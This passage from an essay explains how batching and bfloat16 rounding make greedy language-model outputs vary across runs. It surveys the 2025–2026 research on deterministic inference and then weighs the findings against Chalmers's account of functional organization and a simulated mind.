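Less extreme numbers can have the same effect. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 100 from the first pair and 0.8 from the second, and rounds the total of 100.8 up to 101.

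A language model's scores come from many sums like these, often with thousands of terms each. In programming, a "reduction" is any operation that combines many numbers into one. Most models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose many cores can either split one sum among themselves or work on separate sums.

The order in which the cores add numbers depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two cores add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for one user. If there are no other requests, the cores split the sum so that neither is idle, and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each core can take whole sums and compute ((a + b) + c) + d. If the numbers are 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and each addition is rounded to a whole number, the user would get 101 on a quiet server and 100 on a busy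 one.

### From a rounding difference to a different answer

A change this small matters only if two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show two greedy runs of the same model that had written the same text up to a certain point. The next token was going to be "know" or "have":

| Token | Probability in the first run | Probability in the second run |
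|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |

The first run continued with "know" and the second with "have". The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e^d, where d is the difference between their scores. The score for "know" was therefore higher by about 0.125 in the first run, and the two scores were nearly equal in the second. Many models calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the smallest possible change to a score between 16 and 32 is 0.125. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th token, which reversed the order of the top two tokens and changed the rest of the text.

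The rest of the answer changes because the model reads its own output. Once one run has written "know" and the other "have", every later step starts from different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server receiving six requests a second. Many of the paired answers agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most disagreed again almost at once. Comparing the answers position by position exaggerates the disagreement, since one extra word shifts everything after it, but the texts had clearly diverged.

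At any one step, the top two scores are rarely close enough for batching to change the model's choice. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices at 32,640 steps when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. Only 62 choices (0.19 per cent) changed, all at steps where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. But an answer has many steps, and if each had an independent 0.19 per cent chance of changing, a 500-token answer would have about a 61 per cent chance of containing at least one change.

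### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token they split, with 992 giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The 992 split further at later near-ties.

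The lab then replaced some of the model's kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs for each operation, with batch-invariant ones. These add up a request's numbers in the same order however many other requests there are. In the example with four numbers, a batch-invariant kernel might always calculate (a + b) + (c + d), even when both cores already have enough to do. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

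The new kernels were also slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with its usual kernels, 55 seconds with the first version of the new ones, and 42 seconds after the lab improved one of them.

### Precision and accuracy

Keeping more digits makes these changes smaller. The 32-bit format float32 keeps about seven significant digits, while bfloat16 keeps two or three. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated their comparison in different formats, 320 choices changed in bfloat16, 45 in the more precise 16-bit format float16, and none in float32. The smallest change in the gap between the top two scores was exactly eight times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, as expected from the difference in the number of digits they keep.

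Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Results varied most across set-ups for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. One of these, with 7 billion parameters, attempted the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. In bfloat16, the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups was 9 percentage points for its score and about 9,200 tokens for the length of its answers. In float32, neither varied.

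On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90 per cent of this model's answers differed somewhere between set-ups in bfloat16, compared with 2.2 per cent in float32. Float32 takes about twice as much time and memory as bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues cut float32's memory use by a third by storing the model in 16 bits and converting each part to 32 bits just before using it.

### What depends on timing and what does not

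Thinking Machines Lab points out that language models rarely need atomic adds when they generate text. In an atomic add, the GPU adds each core's result to a running total as it arrives. Cores finish their work at slightly unpredictable times, so the order of addition can differ from run to run, and many programmers had blamed this race for the varying answers. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result every time. The cores may have finished in a different order each time, but the program combined their results in a fixed order, so an early result had to wait.

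There are exceptions. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that some models with compressed weights gave different results on repeated runs under the same conditions, and traced this to atomic adds, whose order can depend on details such as whether the chip has slowed down from heat. Qi and colleagues found that one GPU's default program for the attention operation could produce different texts from the same prompt, even with no other requests in the batch. Disabling that program solved the problem, though they did not establish the cause.

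If the order of operations is fixed, their speed doesn't affect the result. Cankaya wrote a program for an ordinary processor that imitates every rounding step of several kinds of GPU, and it reproduced a small language model's calculations to the last bit. The program is presumably far slower than the GPU, but it performs the same additions in the same order.

| What changes | Order of additions | Result |
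|---|---|---|
| The same program runs at a lower speed | same | same |
| An ordinary processor imitates each of the GPU's steps | same | same |
| Other users send different text, but the batch has the same shape | same | same |
| The batch size changes | may change | may change |
| Cores add to a shared total as they finish | may change on every run | may change on every run |

Cankaya found the result in the third row in every experiment. Some models could be exceptions. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that certain designs send each token to one of several specialized parts of the network, and that if these parts have limited capacity, the other tokens in the batch can affect the calculation.

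Except in those designs, other users affect the answer only through the timing of their requests, not the content. If another request arrives a moment earlier, the batch may be larger when the model chooses between "know" and "have". The prompt stays the same and the timing affects only how the computer rounds, whereas an agent in a game that keeps moving has to act on out-of-date information.

Slowing the server can therefore change an answer indirectly. Suppose six requests arrive every second and each takes five seconds, so about 30 are in progress at once. If the server runs at half speed, each request takes ten seconds and about 60 are in progress, which may change the order of the additions. If the users also slow down to three requests a second, the number in progress returns to about 30.

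### The present cost of a fixed order

The two most widely used open programs for running language models on servers, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic modes based on batch-invariant kernels. A GPU works fastest when it can divide up small and large batches differently, and these modes are slow because they prevent this. Gond and colleagues found that a server in SGLang's ordinary mode produced 845 tokens a second with ten requests and 931 with eleven. If the eleventh request needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

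Several groups found methods with less overhead in 2026. Gond and colleagues' system generates text quickly in the ordinary way, then recalculates a block of tokens in a fixed order and replaces any that do not match. It does this only for the users who need it. Zhao and colleagues keep the batch size constant. Their system reads each prompt separately, then always generates text in a batch of 256, filling any empty places with dummy requests. Its output was 15 to 324 per cent higher than with batch-invariant kernels, although it wastes a lot of computation when there are few real requests. The Chinese company DeepSeek designed its own batch-invariant kernels, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes their overhead as minimal.

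The smallest measured slowdown in serving a range of workloads comes from *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Its method keeps many of the ordinary fast kernels but stops the batch from influencing which kernel the server uses. In November 2026 they reported that the method, when tuned to the load, took 4 to 17 per cent longer per token than a standard server, while the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as the standard server.

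Those modes also do not always work. Qin and colleagues define inference as deterministic if, on a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt always produces the same scores, down to the last bit, however the server schedules the work. They tested four versions of the two deterministic modes on Google's Gemma3-4B model, and all four sometimes failed. A server may vary the batch size, whether it processes a long prompt all at once or in pieces, and whether it reuses calculations from an earlier request. Qin and colleagues' own system, which has a computer-checked proof covering such choices, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

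When such a system works, other requests can change when a request runs but not the sequence of states it goes through, as Zhao and colleagues put it. The irregular delays then amount to changes in a pace that all parts of the computation share.

### Exact numbers and coarser descriptions

Without a fixed order, two runs can give different answers to the same prompt. Whether they still share a functional organization depends on the level of description. Suppose the parts of an automaton are the exact numbers that the model calculates. From the same earlier numbers, a run with one request might calculate a score of 24.625 and a run with 32 requests a score of 24.5. A rule of Chalmers's kind must give the same result from the same numbers, so the two runs implement different automata. If the automaton also includes partial sums, the runs can differ even when they produce identical text, because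 only one of them calculates c + d separately.

We can get back to a single set of rules by treating the batch size as an input. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the server as a whole is deterministic, because the same set of requests always produces the same answers. On this description, the two runs have the same organization but different inputs, as the person with the stick does at different speeds. But batch size would be a strange input to a mind, since it carries no information about Feynman or the person asking.

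A coarser description could leave out the batch size and count 24.625 and 24.5 as the same state. That state would sometimes lead to "Queens" and sometimes to "New York City", but an ordinary CSA allows only one next state. Chalmers says that simple changes to his definitions would extend them to nondeterministic automata, whose rules allow several next states, and to probabilistic automata, whose rules also give each next state a probability. A probabilistic automaton could give "Queens" a probability of 99.2 per cent at this point and "New York City" 0.8 per cent, and all 1,000 runs would then be runs of the same automaton.

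Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty point out that a batch of a given shape always produces the same rounding, so the model follows one of a few arithmetic paths and the variation is not really random. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics in their tests, presumably because the GPU added the numbers in the same order for all three. With texts of 512 tokens, the batch size made no difference. A server that handled every request alone would give the same answer about Feynman all 1,000 times, not 992 times. The 99.2 per cent figure therefore partly reflects the traffic during the test, and a quiet server would need different probabilities from a busy one. A nondeterministic automaton, which lists both continuations as possible without giving their probabilities, fits both servers but is less informative.

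The probabilistic description is more natural for a chatbot that picks its tokens at random. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that language models implement probability distributions, not fixed functions, and that engineers should try to reproduce the distribution. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, the probabilities of "know" in the two runs differ by only about 3 percentage points, so a model that chose at random would behave almost the same way in both. With greedy decoding, this small difference is enough to make the two runs choose different words every time.

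### The tenth decimal place

Chalmers thinks a discrete simulation of a brain needs to match it only to within the brain's own noise. One objection is that tiny errors grow in a chaotic system, so a simulation that rounds its numbers may soon do something the brain did not. Chalmers replied that mental processes are unlikely to depend on the tenth decimal place of any quantity, and that a simulation need not repeat what the brain did on a given occasion, as long as it does something the brain "might have produced" had the noise been slightly different.

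The answers about Feynman pass this test at the point where they first differ, since Queens is part of New York City and both statements are true. But Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Each problem has one correct answer, so at least one of the two answers to each of those 33 was wrong. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that required the model to call an outside program and found that changing the batch altered the call in two of them, so an agent could take a different action because of other people's traffic.

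Even these cases are compatible with Chalmers's standard, which concerns what a system might have done rather than what it ought to have done. A student who is unsure of a sum might also get it right one time and wrong the next. The standard would face a problem if some batch sizes reliably made a model less capable or gave it different habits, because the runs would then differ in their dispositions as well as their outputs.

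The results from Yuan and colleagues mostly count against this, because rounding had a large effect on which problems the model solved in a single run but very little on how good it was at solving them. On the set of 500 problems, over 90 per cent of the reasoning model's answers differed between set-ups, but the standard deviation of its score was only about 1 percentage point. The figure of 9 points on the competition comes from only 30 problems, and a model with an even chance of solving each one would vary by about 9 points from run to run through luck alone. When the researchers let the same model choose tokens at random and averaged 64 attempts at each problem, its score varied by less than half a point across six set-ups.

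Chalmers's reason for ignoring small differences is harder to apply to language models. Noise in a brain is unavoidable, so no brain could rely on the tenth decimal place. A language model can run without such noise, as the 1,000 identical answers show, so in principle it could rely on every digit it keeps. Moreover, rounding in bfloat16 affects the third digit, not the tenth. A defender of Chalmers has to argue instead that the last digits contribute nothing useful to the model's processing. The steady average scores are good evidence for that, at least on mathematics problems.

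Small rounding differences can do harm when two programs are supposed to agree. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers from a model and another adjusts the model according to how good the answers were. The second program recalculates the probability of each token, often adding the numbers in a different order. Xin and colleagues found that the two programs' probabilities matched exactly for between 1 and 48 per cent of tokens. Neither program's rounding is better, but the usual training method assumes that the answers came from the same model it is adjusting, and the mismatch can make training collapse. Thinking Machines Lab avoided a collapse by making the two programs' numbers identical, and also by using a standard correction for the mismatch.

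Suppose Simone's engineers ran her simulation on a shared server without fixing the order of addition. Heavy traffic could change a close decision, such as whether to take a job in another city, and the copy's life would be different from then on. By Chalmers's standard, the copy could still have Simone's mind, because she would have done something Simone might have done. But she would not have Simone's life, and Mogensen's comparison requires the same life at every speed. The engineers would therefore have to fix the order of every addition, so that server traffic could change only how long the life took.
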